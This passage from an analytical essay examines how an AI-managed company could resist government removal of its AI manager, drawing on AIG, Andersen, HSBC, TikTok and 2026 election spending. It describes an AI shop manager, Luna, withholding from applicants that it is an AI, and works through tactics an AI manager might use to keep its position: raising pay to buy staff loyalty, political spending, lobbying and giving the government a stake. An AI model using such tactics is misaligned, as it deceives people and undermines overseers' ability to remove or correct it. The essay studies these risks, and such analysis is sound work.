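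Lawsuits are less promising. Shareholders usually can't claim a company's seized assets, and AIG's shareholders failed because the claims they brought belonged to the company. Shareholders can more easily sue their own directors, but those lawsuits could hurt the AI manager. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The alleged facts suggested that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors who approve whatever an AI manager recommends could face similar lawsuits.

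A shareholder who sued the directors for giving in to the government would have a weaker case. Delaware judges mostly defer to a board's honest business decisions, and they don't expect directors to break the law for profit.

### When the owners dismiss the AI manager themselves

In March 2005, pressure from New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, led AIG's directors to push out their chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, without the state seizing any shares. Greenberg had run AIG for almost forty years and later fought the government over its shares. Spitzer was investigating the company's accounts and could have charged the company itself. The directors knew that an indictment had put the accounting firm Arthur Andersen out of business three years earlier.

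Investors can also force out a chief executive. In June 2017, after months of scandals and investigations at the ride-hailing company Uber, five investors with about 40% of the votes demanded that its founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resign. He left the job within a day, even though he had shares and a seat on the board.

The example company's shareholders have limited liability, so they can't lose more than they invested. But they could still decide that keeping the AI manager is too risky. Suppose that with the AI manager in place, the company is worth $20 billion if the government does nothing and $2 billion if a freeze ruins the business. If the shareholders dismiss the AI manager, the company is certain to be worth $6 billion. On those figures, they should keep the AI manager unless they think the chance of ruin is above 78%.

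The result changes if a substitute AI can do most of the job. If the company would be worth $16 billion with the substitute, the owners should give up their current AI manager once the chance of ruin passes 22%. A government that makes a believable threat and suggests a decent substitute might not need to seize anything.

Directors would probably give in sooner than the owners. They may own few shares, so they gain little from the extra $14 billion, but they could face lawsuits and damaged reputations if the AI manager commits a crime. Pension funds may not be very determined either. A fund with 1% of its assets in the company would lose 0.7% of its total assets if the AI manager were removed, and it probably also owns shares in rivals that would pick up some of the lost business. The founder has much more reason to hold out than the directors or the pension funds.

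### Employees and the OpenAI letter

Employees can sometimes overturn a decision about who runs their company. On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, most of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. More than 700 eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

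Employees risked little by threatening to leave OpenAI, because Microsoft had offered to hire anyone who did. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and they stood to lose that money if the company collapsed. The board had good reason to take the threat seriously, since it couldn't build or run AI models without them.

Employees of an AI-run company have much less power to resist by threatening to resign. If all 300 left, the example company would struggle with work that requires a person's physical presence or signature, but the AI manager could keep setting prices and answering customers. The threat would also put less pressure on the government than it did on OpenAI's board, because the government doesn't depend on these employees for its own work.

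The employees would have more leverage once the AI manager was gone. The new managers would need people who knew the company's systems, just as Commerce Secretary Sawyer needed the steel companies' presidents to run the mills in 1952. If all 300 employees refused to explain how those systems worked, they could delay a takeover by months. But the government could offer them a lot of money to stay. If they earn $200,000 each on average, doubling their pay for a year would cost an extra $60 million, which is trivial compared with the company's value.

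Other workers might welcome the seizure, and so might unions, because the company would have to hire many more people if humans took over the AI manager's work.

### Whether staff would be loyal to an AI manager

The OpenAI employees were defending a person most of them had worked with. Andon Market, the San Francisco gift shop where Luna hired the staff, provides a little evidence of how employees feel when their boss is software. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit.

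According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a call of five to 15 minutes. It didn't always disclose that it was an AI unless asked. Luna said that mentioning this in a job listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Hiring people this way probably makes them less loyal to an AI manager.

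In August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but humans were heavily involved in the decision. Luna had written an attendance policy, but the staff handbook was no longer in its working memory. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) says that an Andon Labs employee told Luna to find it. Luna first recommended a formal warning. The employee replied that the worker had already received several warnings, and reported having told the worker to think about whether the job was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after that message, which Andon Labs itself called a leading question. The company admits in its write-up, quoted by Pirate Wires (2026), that "Luna needed a nudge from us". People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

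The remaining staff did not seem upset about the dismissal, but none of those quoted sounds ready to resign to save Luna. One part-time employee told Pirate Wires that this was the easiest job he had ever had and that his boss was "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried about the shop losing money. Another, Felix Johnson, said in NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* that having an AI watching was "not that bad, at least not yet". Luna can look at still images from a security camera, and it tightened the rules on phone use after seeing an employee use a phone during a quiet hour. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, which draws on a report in TIME, reports that employees called the experience "nauseating" and "disgusting".

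This evidence comes from a handful of people in an experiment that had lost almost $40,000 by August. Andon Labs is also their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Its launch post, quoted by Fortune (2026), states that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". This protects the employees well, but it also means they have little to lose if Luna goes and less reason to defend their manager.

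The example company's employees might behave differently if they were richer. An AI manager that wanted their support could raise everybody's pay by $200,000 a year for $60 million, or 6% of an annual profit of $1 billion. It could also give them shares. A company with 78,000 employees, like Montgomery Ward, could not afford this. But the example company's employees would be loyal because of the money, so a government that matched it could win them over.

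They might not even object to a different AI. The Next Web reported in August that Luna was built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (December 2026) shows a screen in the shop listing Luna's model as Claude Fable 5.2. Andon Labs had changed the model and kept the name. If a government replaced the example company's AI manager in the same way, some staff might not notice.

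### Customers who want their AI back

Some customers become attached to a particular AI model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users liked GPT-4o's warm style, and some regarded it as a friend or partner. Users protested online under the slogan "keep4o". Within about a day, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised to restore the model for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so within a week. He also promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

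In late January 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested and signed petitions again, but this time OpenAI went ahead, though it let business customers keep GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT until April.

In 2025 the protesters wanted something that OpenAI could restore cheaply, and they could cancel their subscriptions if it refused. By 2026 there were too few of them to sway the company. A government that removed an AI manager would have no subscriptions to lose, so customers would have to threaten to vote against it. Affection for the AI probably wouldn't produce enough votes on its own. In addition, the example company's customers are businesses, which are unlikely to feel attached to a supplier's pricing software.

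Businesses have a better reason to object, because an interruption could stop their own work. If an outage cost each of the 50,000 customers $2,000 a day, together they would lose $100 million a day. After ten days they would have lost $1 billion, as much as prosecutors might hope to collect from the company's accounts.

The government may be one of these customers. In 2005 a patent-holding firm called NTP sought a court order that could have shut down BlackBerry email in the United States. The Justice Department asked the judge to protect service for federal employees, who relied on the devices. BlackBerry's maker settled for $612.5 million in March 2006, before the judge decided whether to order a shutdown. If hospitals, tax offices and army bases used the example company's services, officials who wanted to freeze its accounts would have to persuade colleagues who needed the company to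 keep operating.

How well this protects the company depends on how easily customers can switch. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that people don't lose control just by handing decisions to AI, since they may keep ways to replace it. For a customer, these could include a contract with a second supplier and a usable copy of its own data. Both cost money, so a customer that expects no trouble will be tempted to skip them. If most customers do, it will be much harder for the government to act against the company, even though no customer meant to protect it.

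### Harm to bystanders as a restraint

Officials can foresee these losses before anyone protests. The US Department of Justice lets federal prosecutors consider harm to a company's employees, investors, pensioners and customers when deciding whether to charge it. The department recognises that many of these people may have had no part in the crime and no way to prevent it.

The Justice Department's policy of letting prosecutors consider harm to innocent people is a fairly weak protection, because they don't have to consider it. Almost every conviction of a company hurts somebody innocent, and under the policy that harm alone doesn't rule out a prosecution. Shareholders who made a lot of money from widespread crime get less sympathy, even if they knew nothing about it. A company can't enforce the policy in court. The policy also covers only criminal charges, so it wouldn't restrain a president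 using emergency powers or a Congress that had decided to ban AI managers.

If the harm to innocent people would be serious, prosecutors can offer a deferred prosecution agreement. They file charges but agree to drop them later if the company pays, reforms and obeys the agreement. Such agreements became much more common after Arthur Andersen collapsed.

Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 85,000 employees, 28,000 of them in the United States. In March 2002 the Justice Department announced that it was charging the firm with obstruction of justice because its staff had destroyed documents about Enron, a client that had collapsed in an accounting scandal. The maximum fine was only $500,000, but the Taipei Times (2002) reported that many people in the business thought Andersen was almost certain to fail, perhaps before any verdict. Employees rallied outside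 the courthouse in Houston in T-shirts reading "I am Arthur Andersen".

The rally didn't stop clients from leaving or a jury from convicting the firm in June, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions. By then the firm had about 200 employees left.

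Prosecutors indicted Andersen even though they had been warned that an indictment would be fatal and tens of thousands of jobs were at risk. According to *Andersen's Fall From Grace* (Brickey, 2003), they went ahead partly because Andersen had a long history of trouble with regulators and refused to admit guilt as a firm. The example company has about 1% as many employees as Andersen had in the United States, so the threat of job losses would protect it even less.

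Many of Andersen's people also found work elsewhere. JD Supra's *The Destruction Of Arthur Andersen And The Use Of DPAs* notes that all four remaining big accounting firms have had former Andersen partners in leading positions. Andersen's clients still needed audits, so much of the work moved to other firms, and people moved with it.

Fear of harming bystanders protected HSBC. In December 2012 the bank admitted that it had let Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers launder at least $881 million and had broken American sanctions. It paid $1.92 billion and accepted an outside monitor for five years under a deferred prosecution agreement. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee found in 2016 that Attorney General Eric Holder had turned down an internal recommendation to prosecute, because senior officials feared that prosecution would harm the financial system. British officials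 had warned Washington of the same risk.

But HSBC had replaced almost all of its senior managers by the time it signed its agreement with prosecutors. Prosecutors could make a similar agreement with the example company. To protect bystanders, they could spare the company a conviction so that it survives and keeps serving its customers without interruption, but require its directors to dismiss the AI manager.

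Prosecutors may also exaggerate the danger to bystanders. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, searched a database of convicted organisations and found no publicly traded company that failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Many of the convictions came with plea agreements that required the same reforms as a deferred prosecution agreement, so he thinks the Justice Department should prosecute more companies.

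The study may understate the risk that a conviction destroys a company. If prosecutors gave deferred prosecution agreements to the companies most likely to collapse, the ones they convicted were sturdier. Andersen was a partnership, so it falls outside Markoff's count. It was also unusually fragile, because a convicted accounting firm could not continue auditing public companies.

The example company doesn't depend on a licence of that kind, so it would probably survive a conviction. Freezing its bank accounts is much more dangerous, because the company then can't pay for computing. Officials worried about customers could prosecute without freezing the accounts, but the AI manager would still have money to spend.

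### Where the interests split

Customers are probably the company's most useful defenders. There are many of them, their losses begin at once, and they can restrain officials without organising. Shareholders have more at stake, but they may dismiss the AI manager themselves. Employees are too few to matter much, except during a handover.

Customers' support also has limits. They want the service to continue, and a government can often ensure that while leaving shareholders with nothing. On Friday, March 10, 2023, regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, which held deposits for thousands of technology startups. Over the weekend, more than 3,500 chief executives and founders signed a petition asking the government to protect depositors, because many companies could not otherwise pay their staff. On Sunday, officials guaranteed every deposit. The customers had their money on Monday, so the petitioners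 had no further reason to object, even though the shareholders had lost their investment.

The government can also help customers without taking control of the company. In February 2024 hackers disabled Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for much of the American health system, and many hospitals and pharmacies had trouble getting paid. Medicare advanced doctors and hospitals more than $3 billion to keep them operating. Nexperia's carmaker customers likewise needed chips, and who owned the company mattered far less to them.

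The table estimates the cost of satisfying each group if the government removed the example company's AI manager. It assumes that each employee earns $200,000 and owns $200,000 in shares, that each customer pays $60,000 a year, and that the new managers charge 20% more. The public shareholders' $8.4 billion includes the employees' losses on their shares.

| Group | Loss if the AI manager goes | What might satisfy them | Cost to the government |
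|---|---|---|---|
| Public shareholders | $8.4 billion | Full compensation | $8.4 billion |
| Founder | $5.6 billion | Full compensation | $5.6 billion |
| Employees | $42 million in shares, and possibly their jobs | Double pay for a year | $60 million |
| Customers | $600 million a year in higher prices | A subsidy for a year while they look for other suppliers | $600 million |

The government could deprive the owners of most of their allies for $660 million, less than 5% of what the owners would lose. It might need to spend less, because some customers would rather switch suppliers than fight.

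This plan fails if only the AI manager can keep the service running. The officials who took over Silicon Valley Bank knew how to run a bank. If the example company's new managers needed six months to learn the business, a government that wanted to spare the customers would have to leave the AI manager at work until then. The government could still remove the AI manager's most dangerous powers first, but only if the company's systems already allowed payments to be separated from customer service.

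The owners could also try to bring customers' interests closer to their own by having the company sell them shares at a discount. A customer that had bought $100,000 of shares would lose $70,000 if the AI manager were removed. That is more than it pays the company for a year of services, so a one-year subsidy worth $12,000 would no longer satisfy it.

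## How a company gains political defenders

Politicians have to authorise and enforce most seizures, so a company with enough political support can keep operating after losing in court. An AI-run company could win that support by giving a few people a large stake in its survival and by making itself useful to many others.

### Why a few big losers can beat millions of small winners

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often defeat much larger ones. When a group wins a change in the law, even members who did nothing benefit, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. One member will pay for a whole campaign only if that member's gain exceeds the cost, or F × V > C, where V is the group's total gain, F is the member's fraction of it and C is the cost. A group with a very large member usually has somebody who meets this condition,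 but in a group of millions nobody does unless an organiser can offer people something extra for joining.

Suppose Congress took the example company without paying, dismissed the AI manager and shared the remaining $6 billion among about 340 million Americans. A $50 million campaign would raise the chance of stopping this by one percentage point.

| Who | If the seizure goes ahead | Value of one percentage point |
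|---|---|---|
| Founder | Loses $8 billion | $80 million |
| Pension fund with 5% | Loses $1 billion | $10 million |
| Employee with $200,000 in shares | Loses $200,000 | $2,000 |
| Customer facing 20% higher prices | Loses $12,000 a year | $120 a year |
| Average American | Gains $18 | 18 cents |

The founder would pay for the whole campaign and still come out $30 million ahead. The pension funds could contribute nothing and benefit anyway. Hardly anyone would spend an hour writing to a senator over 18 cents.

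Olson's theory is better at predicting who will lobby than how people will vote. Voting takes little effort, and candidates have a good reason to organise the large group. People may also support a seizure because they fear the AI manager, and the $18 doesn't measure that fear.

### Jobs, taxes and lobbyists

Members of Congress protect employers in their own districts, but the example company's 300 jobs would earn it little protection. Even a project that supports jobs in many states can lose its funding. In 2009 the Senate voted 58–40 to stop buying Lockheed Martin's F-22 fighter, which had suppliers in 44 states.

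The customers are a better political asset. If the 50,000 businesses were spread evenly across the 435 House districts, each district would have about 115, including some local employers whose calls the representative returns.

Losing the company's taxes would matter much more to a town or a small country than to the US government. At the 21% federal rate, the company's $1 billion profit would bring in $210 million a year, which the Treasury collects from all taxpayers in about 20 minutes. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, which employed thousands of people there. Ireland challenged the order in court, partly to stay attractive to foreign investors, and finally lost in 2024.

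The company could also afford a large lobbying operation. Meta, one of the biggest corporate lobbyists in Washington, spent about $24 million on lobbying there in 2024, equal to 2.4% of the example company's profit.

### Political spending when software decides

American companies may spend unlimited amounts on political advertising if they act independently of the candidates. The Supreme Court established this in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), a 5–4 decision about a nonprofit company that wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton. Companies still can't give money directly to federal candidates, but they can give unlimited sums to super PACs, groups that campaign for or against candidates without coordinating with them.

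The right would belong to the example company, even if its AI manager chose the candidates and wrote the advertisements. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion relied partly on voters' interest in hearing political arguments from any source, and that reasoning covers an advertisement by an AI manager. He also described companies as associations of citizens, but this argument is weaker if no citizen chose the message.

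Kennedy thought shareholders who disliked a company's political spending could correct it through corporate democracy. The example company's public shareholders could try to elect directors who would stop the spending, but a founder with 40% of the votes could probably defeat them.

Justice Stevens objected in his dissent that corporations have "no consciences, no beliefs, no feelings, no thoughts, no desires". An AI manager worsens the problem because its training may have given it aims that the owners don't share. It could spend the pension funds' money to keep its position. Human executives do this too, but they can be questioned about it under oath.

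A law that banned all political spending by AI-run companies would probably fail under *Citizens United*. A rule that a human director must approve each political payment would have a better chance, because the company could still speak. Federal law already limits who can decide on a company's election spending by barring foreign nationals from taking part. But the rule would achieve little if the directors approved every payment as readily as they approve everything else.

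### TikTok's users and the 2024 law

The video app TikTok is the best-documented test of whether a popular company can escape a forced sale. President Trump first ordered a ban on its Chinese owner, ByteDance, in August 2020 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Judges blocked that order because the act exempts informational materials. Three people who made their living from TikTok videos won one of the rulings.

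By 2024 TikTok had about 170 million American users, and many in Congress feared that China could use the app to collect their data or secretly manipulate what they saw. On March 7, TikTok showed users a message urging them to contact their representatives about a bill to force a sale. The message set off what the D.C. Circuit (2024) called "a deluge of calls". A House committee approved the bill 50–0 the same day, and some members took the calls as further evidence that the app had too much influence.

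President Biden signed the law on April 24, 2024. ByteDance had 270 days to sell, and the prohibitions were due to start on January 19, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if a sale was well under way. Once the prohibitions took effect, app stores and hosting companies that kept TikTok available would risk penalties of $5,000 per user.

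### How the courts answered

TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users argued that the law violated freedom of speech. The D.C. Circuit applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and unanimously upheld the law on December 6, 2024. The judges reasoned that the law ended a foreign adversary's control without restricting speech, because new owners could show the same videos.

During more than two years of negotiations, TikTok proposed a milder remedy, under which the software company Oracle would inspect its source code and the government could shut the app down in some circumstances. Officials replied that they couldn't monitor compliance well enough. The D.C. Circuit deferred to their judgment, even though the government had no specific intelligence that China had manipulated TikTok's content in the United States.

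The example company might make a similar offer that includes a human overseer and an off-switch, and a court might accept the same answer from officials. But the judges relied on a long history of limits on foreign control of broadcasting and communications, and Congress has no comparable history of limiting who or what manages an ordinary domestic company.

TikTok also called the law a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. According to the law blog Notice & Comment, the court answered that "the Act is not a punishment" and compared it to a restriction on who may enter a line of business. The court considered what legislatures had historically used as punishment, whether the law served a purpose other than punishment, and whether Congress had meant to punish. Unlike confiscation, the law let ByteDance sell TikTok and keep the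 money.

Companies occasionally win by arguing that a law was written to punish them. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a New York law on this ground. The law had made the utility Consolidated Edison pay for a nuclear plant's shutdown. A law that named the example company and required a new manager would resemble the TikTok law, but one that confiscated the company for its past conduct would be much easier to challenge.

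The court also rejected the takings claim. TikTok argued that the law destroyed all of the app's economic value, but the court found that the law left TikTok several options, including a sale.

On January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law under a less demanding test, relying on the risk to users' data. It considered only the free-speech claim, so the appeals court's rulings on attainder and takings still stand.

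### A year without enforcement

TikTok shut itself down in the United States late on January 18 and came back the next day, after Trump, who was about to return to office, promised to delay the ban. On January 20 he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He delayed enforcement again in April and June, and twice more in September.

These orders went well beyond the single extension Congress had allowed. Attorney General Pam Bondi assured Apple, Google and other companies that they would face no penalties. Those penalties could in theory have reached $850 billion, at $5,000 for each of 170 million users. Congress had left enforcement to the Attorney General, and judges rarely order prosecutors to bring a case, so opponents had no easy way to challenge the delay.

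Lyons (2024), in *What's Next After Court Upholds TikTok Ban*, predicted that such a popular app was unlikely to be shut down despite losing in court. The prediction was right, but ByteDance still lost control of the app. A new American company took it over on January 22, 2026, 368 days after the deadline. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the company. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi firm MGX each took 15%, and other investors, including affiliates of existing ByteDance shareholders, took the rest. ByteDance also kept the American advertising and shopping businesses and licensed its recommendation algorithm to the new company to retrain on American data.

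### What users, investors and the president achieved

TikTok's users failed to stop Congress or persuade the courts in 2024 and 2025, but they made a shutdown unattractive to politicians. Support for a ban fell from 50% of Americans in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024, according to the Pew Research Center, and even Biden, who had signed the law, chose not to enforce it in his last hours as president. The users kept their app, but the outcome is no evidence that they could have kept ByteDance in charge.

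ByteDance's investors did well, but it is unclear how much they influenced the outcome. The trading firm Susquehanna, co-founded by the Republican donor Jeff Yass, owned about 15% of ByteDance. Trump came out against a TikTok ban in March 2024, around the time he met Yass at a donors' event. Trump said they hadn't discussed TikTok. Yass gave $16 million to a pro-Trump super PAC in 2025. The same investors had been unable to stop the bill in Congress, where they would have needed hundreds of votes rather than the support of one president.

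Trump had his own reasons to postpone the TikTok ban. He had millions of followers on the app and believed it had helped him with young voters. A delay also let him influence who would buy the business. The buyers included Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison was his ally, and MGX. MGX had invested in the exchange Binance using $2 billion of a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company part-owned by the Trump family. These connections don't prove that he favoured the buyers for personal gain.

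The president's decision probably mattered most. The users gave him a popular reason for it, and the buyers gave him a way to end the dispute. A company that depends on one politician this way is safe only while that politician remains in office and friendly.

The TikTok deal replaced the app's controlling owner and left much of the software in use. Officials who feared an AI manager would want to remove the AI and keep the owners, since they would have no objection to pension funds holding the shares. But a president might well settle for a deal like TikTok's, announce that trusted investors now owned the company, and leave the AI manager running it.

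### What $250 million bought in 2026

Cryptocurrency and AI groups spent about $250 million on the November 2026 elections to Congress, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). About $170 million of that came from crypto groups. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 seats.

| Contest | Spending | Result |
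|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | Crypto: $64 million to defeat Sherrod Brown | Brown won |
| Nebraska Senate | Crypto: $13.5 million to defeat Dan Osborn | Osborn lost |
| Kentucky Senate, Republican primary | Crypto: nearly $8 million for Andy Barr | Barr won |
| Wisconsin 1st District | Crypto: $1.9 million to re-elect Bryan Steil | Steil lost |
| South Carolina Senate | AI: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
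| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | AI: $8.1 million against Alex Bores, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |

Fairshake, the main crypto network, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The morning after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted 12 competitive general-election races with a known result, and the crypto and AI groups had backed the losing side in nine of them.

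The AI groups also spent heavily against each other. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook, and its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit behind it. The two networks took opposite sides in the race involving Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

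In South Carolina, Annie Andrews used the industry's money against her opponent, whom she called "Data Center Darline", and won. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

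The midterm results may understate the influence of crypto money. Democrats won control of Congress, but *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Fairshake and its affiliates had spent about $75 million supporting Republicans and only $30 million supporting Democrats. Some of their candidates would have lost regardless of who paid for advertising.

Political spending can also win support by making legislators afraid of losing their seats. Brown had lost his in 2024 after crypto groups spent about $40 million against him, and Fairshake claimed credit. In 2025 Congress passed, with votes from both parties, a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to the dollar. The fear had limits, though. Even before Brown returned, the Senate blocked a broader crypto bill, the Clarity Act, in September 2026.

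The example company could match the $64 million spent in Ohio with less than a month's profit. It would probably do better to spend early and quietly, on an exemption in a bill that few voters had heard of. Once a seizure became an election issue, every advertisement an AI manager paid for would give the company's opponents something to campaign against.

### Influence and dependence

Some writers on AI risk expect this kind of political power to grow without any AI system planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and markets serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, staff armies and obey laws. If AI systems do more of this work, governments will have less reason to listen to citizens. Companies that profit from AI can also spend money to shape laws and public opinion, and the new laws can make them even richer.

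A government that relies on tax from AI-run companies has been compared to an oil state, which lives on oil revenue and can ignore its taxpayers. One company couldn't make the United States this dependent. A thousand companies like the example company would pay $210 billion a year in federal tax, about 4% of federal revenue. A finance minister would hesitate to shut down the AIs managing those companies, even though the government would depend on them less than an oil state depends on oil.

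Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes AI profits and distributes the money to citizens, they come to depend on the government, which in turn comes to depend on those profits.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like this one and finds that they all assume technical progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The 2026 elections give some reason to doubt that people will lose influence so smoothly, because voters rejected nearly all of the data centres. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the economy still ran mostly on human work at the time.

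In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and rates each path by how hard it would be to reverse. Barnett rates company influence as reversible but society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse.

Companies can gain influence through lobbying and persuasion, including propaganda written by their own AI systems. Barnett cites one documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. As the economy, the armed forces and people's daily lives come to rely on AI, restraining it does immediate and visible harm, while the danger that restraint prevents may be distant and hard to see.

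The evidence from TikTok and the elections fits this distinction. TikTok's lobbying failed in Congress, and voters can defeat a candidate AI companies spent money to support. But TikTok's users still wanted the app after the Supreme Court ruled against TikTok, and no election could change that. The example company's AI manager would therefore gain more lasting protection from running a hospital's billing system than from buying advertisements for a senator.

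Barnett suggests letting people keep using existing AI systems while governments stop the development of more dangerous ones, which would reduce the losses from restraint. Removing an AI manager's most dangerous powers first would follow the same logic.

### Hostile voters, public shares and rivals

Many Americans would probably welcome action against an AI-run company. In a Pew survey published in September 2025, half of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. The votes against data centres are more recent and stronger evidence, because voters were making real decisions. But those votes were about local construction, and a retired teacher who opposed a data centre might still object if the government seized the teachers' pension fund's shares in the company.

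Public ownership also appeals to people in both parties. In *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, Ma (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, opposes the Sanders plan but admitted that it resonates even with conservatives. Trump has spoken favourably of giving the public "pieces" of AI companies, and Altman had already suggested voluntary government stakes.

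Companies could use this enthusiasm to their advantage. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, calls a small government stake "political insurance" and warns that a government may become less willing to investigate a company it partly owns. Suppose the example company gave the Treasury 5% of its shares, worth $1 billion. The gift would pay for itself if it cut the chance of losing the AI manager from 50% to 45%. The government would then lose $700 million of its own if it removed the AI manager.

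Rivals, by contrast, would benefit from a seizure, and there are few enough of them to organise as easily as the founder. The example company's customers pay it $3 billion a year. If a fifth of them left afterwards, competitors would gain $600 million a year in sales. TikTok faced this kind of opposition from Meta, which owns Instagram. *The Washington Post* revealed in 2022 that Meta had paid a Republican consulting firm to turn the public against TikTok.

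A potential buyer could have even more to gain than a rival. Suppose the government forced a sale of the example company without its AI manager, and an investor bought it for $6 billion. If the investor later got permission to bring the AI manager back, the company would be worth $20 billion again. The $14 billion profit is more than the founder stood to lose, so by Olson's test the buyer would have a stronger reason than the founder to pay for a campaign.

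## Conditions attached to an AI-run company's charter

An AI-run company becomes harder to seize as it gains rich owners, dependent customers and political allies. Before that happens, a state could require the owners to agree that officials may step in, as a condition of letting an AI system manage the company. The state could write this condition into the charter, the document that creates the company, or into a licence to operate. Founders would probably accept, because someone starting a $1 million business gives up very little by agreeing to a suspension that might cost $14 billion ten years later.

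### Why bank owners rarely get compensation

Owners of closely regulated businesses already operate under similar conditions. During the savings and loan crisis, federal regulators took control of Saratoga Savings and Loan, a California lender. Its sole shareholder claimed compensation on the ground that officials had physically occupied Saratoga's property, usually the easiest kind of taking to prove. In *California Housing Securities v. United States* (1992), the Federal Circuit ruled for the government because Saratoga had accepted federal deposit insurance and the supervision that came with it, and so had no right to keep regulators out once they had legal grounds to enter.

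*Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994) concerned a small bank in New York's Chinatown. In 1985 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, declared it insolvent and handed it to the FDIC. The bank's owner disputed the insolvency and later sought compensation. The same court reasoned that bank owners know regulators can close their banks, so they can't reasonably expect payment when that happens. In 2022 the court relied on both decisions in ruling against Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shareholders who sought compensation for the 2008 takeover.

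These cases would help a government against an AI-run company's owners only if the power to intervene existed before they invested. Even then the owners might have a claim, because companies run by software don't have the generations of close supervision that banks have. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the Supreme Court also rejected the idea that people who acquire property after a restriction becomes law can never challenge it as a taking.

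### What a state can't demand in return

Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, a government can't make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it was free to refuse. Coy Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of his land in Florida, much of it wetland. The local water district would issue a permit only if he cut the project to one acre or paid to improve wetlands the district owned miles away. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that even a demand for money must be connected to the harm the project would do and roughly proportional to it. In 2024 the Court held that this rule also applies to conditions imposed by legislatures.

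The Court developed this test for land-use permits, so it is unclear whether it covers company charters. If it does, a requirement to keep a tested substitute for the AI manager should pass easily, because it addresses the harm that would result if the manager failed or was removed. A requirement to surrender the whole company without compensation whenever officials asked would probably fail.

The owners would rely on *Horne*, in which Chief Justice Roberts wrote that selling raisins is not a special benefit granted by the government. They would argue that running a business with software is just as ordinary. The government would reply that it created the company and the limited liability that protects its owners. It would cite *Fahey*, in which a savings association could not keep its charter while challenging the charter's conditions. The government's argument is stronger the more it offers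 in exchange for accepting the conditions.

Companies can also waive their right to a hearing. In *D. H. Overmyer Co. v. Frick Co.* (1972), a warehouse company had agreed that a creditor could obtain a judgment against it without notice. The Supreme Court enforced the agreement because the company had lawyers, understood the terms and got something in return. A charter that every applicant must accept unchanged would be weaker evidence of consent.

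### Delaware's supervised trial

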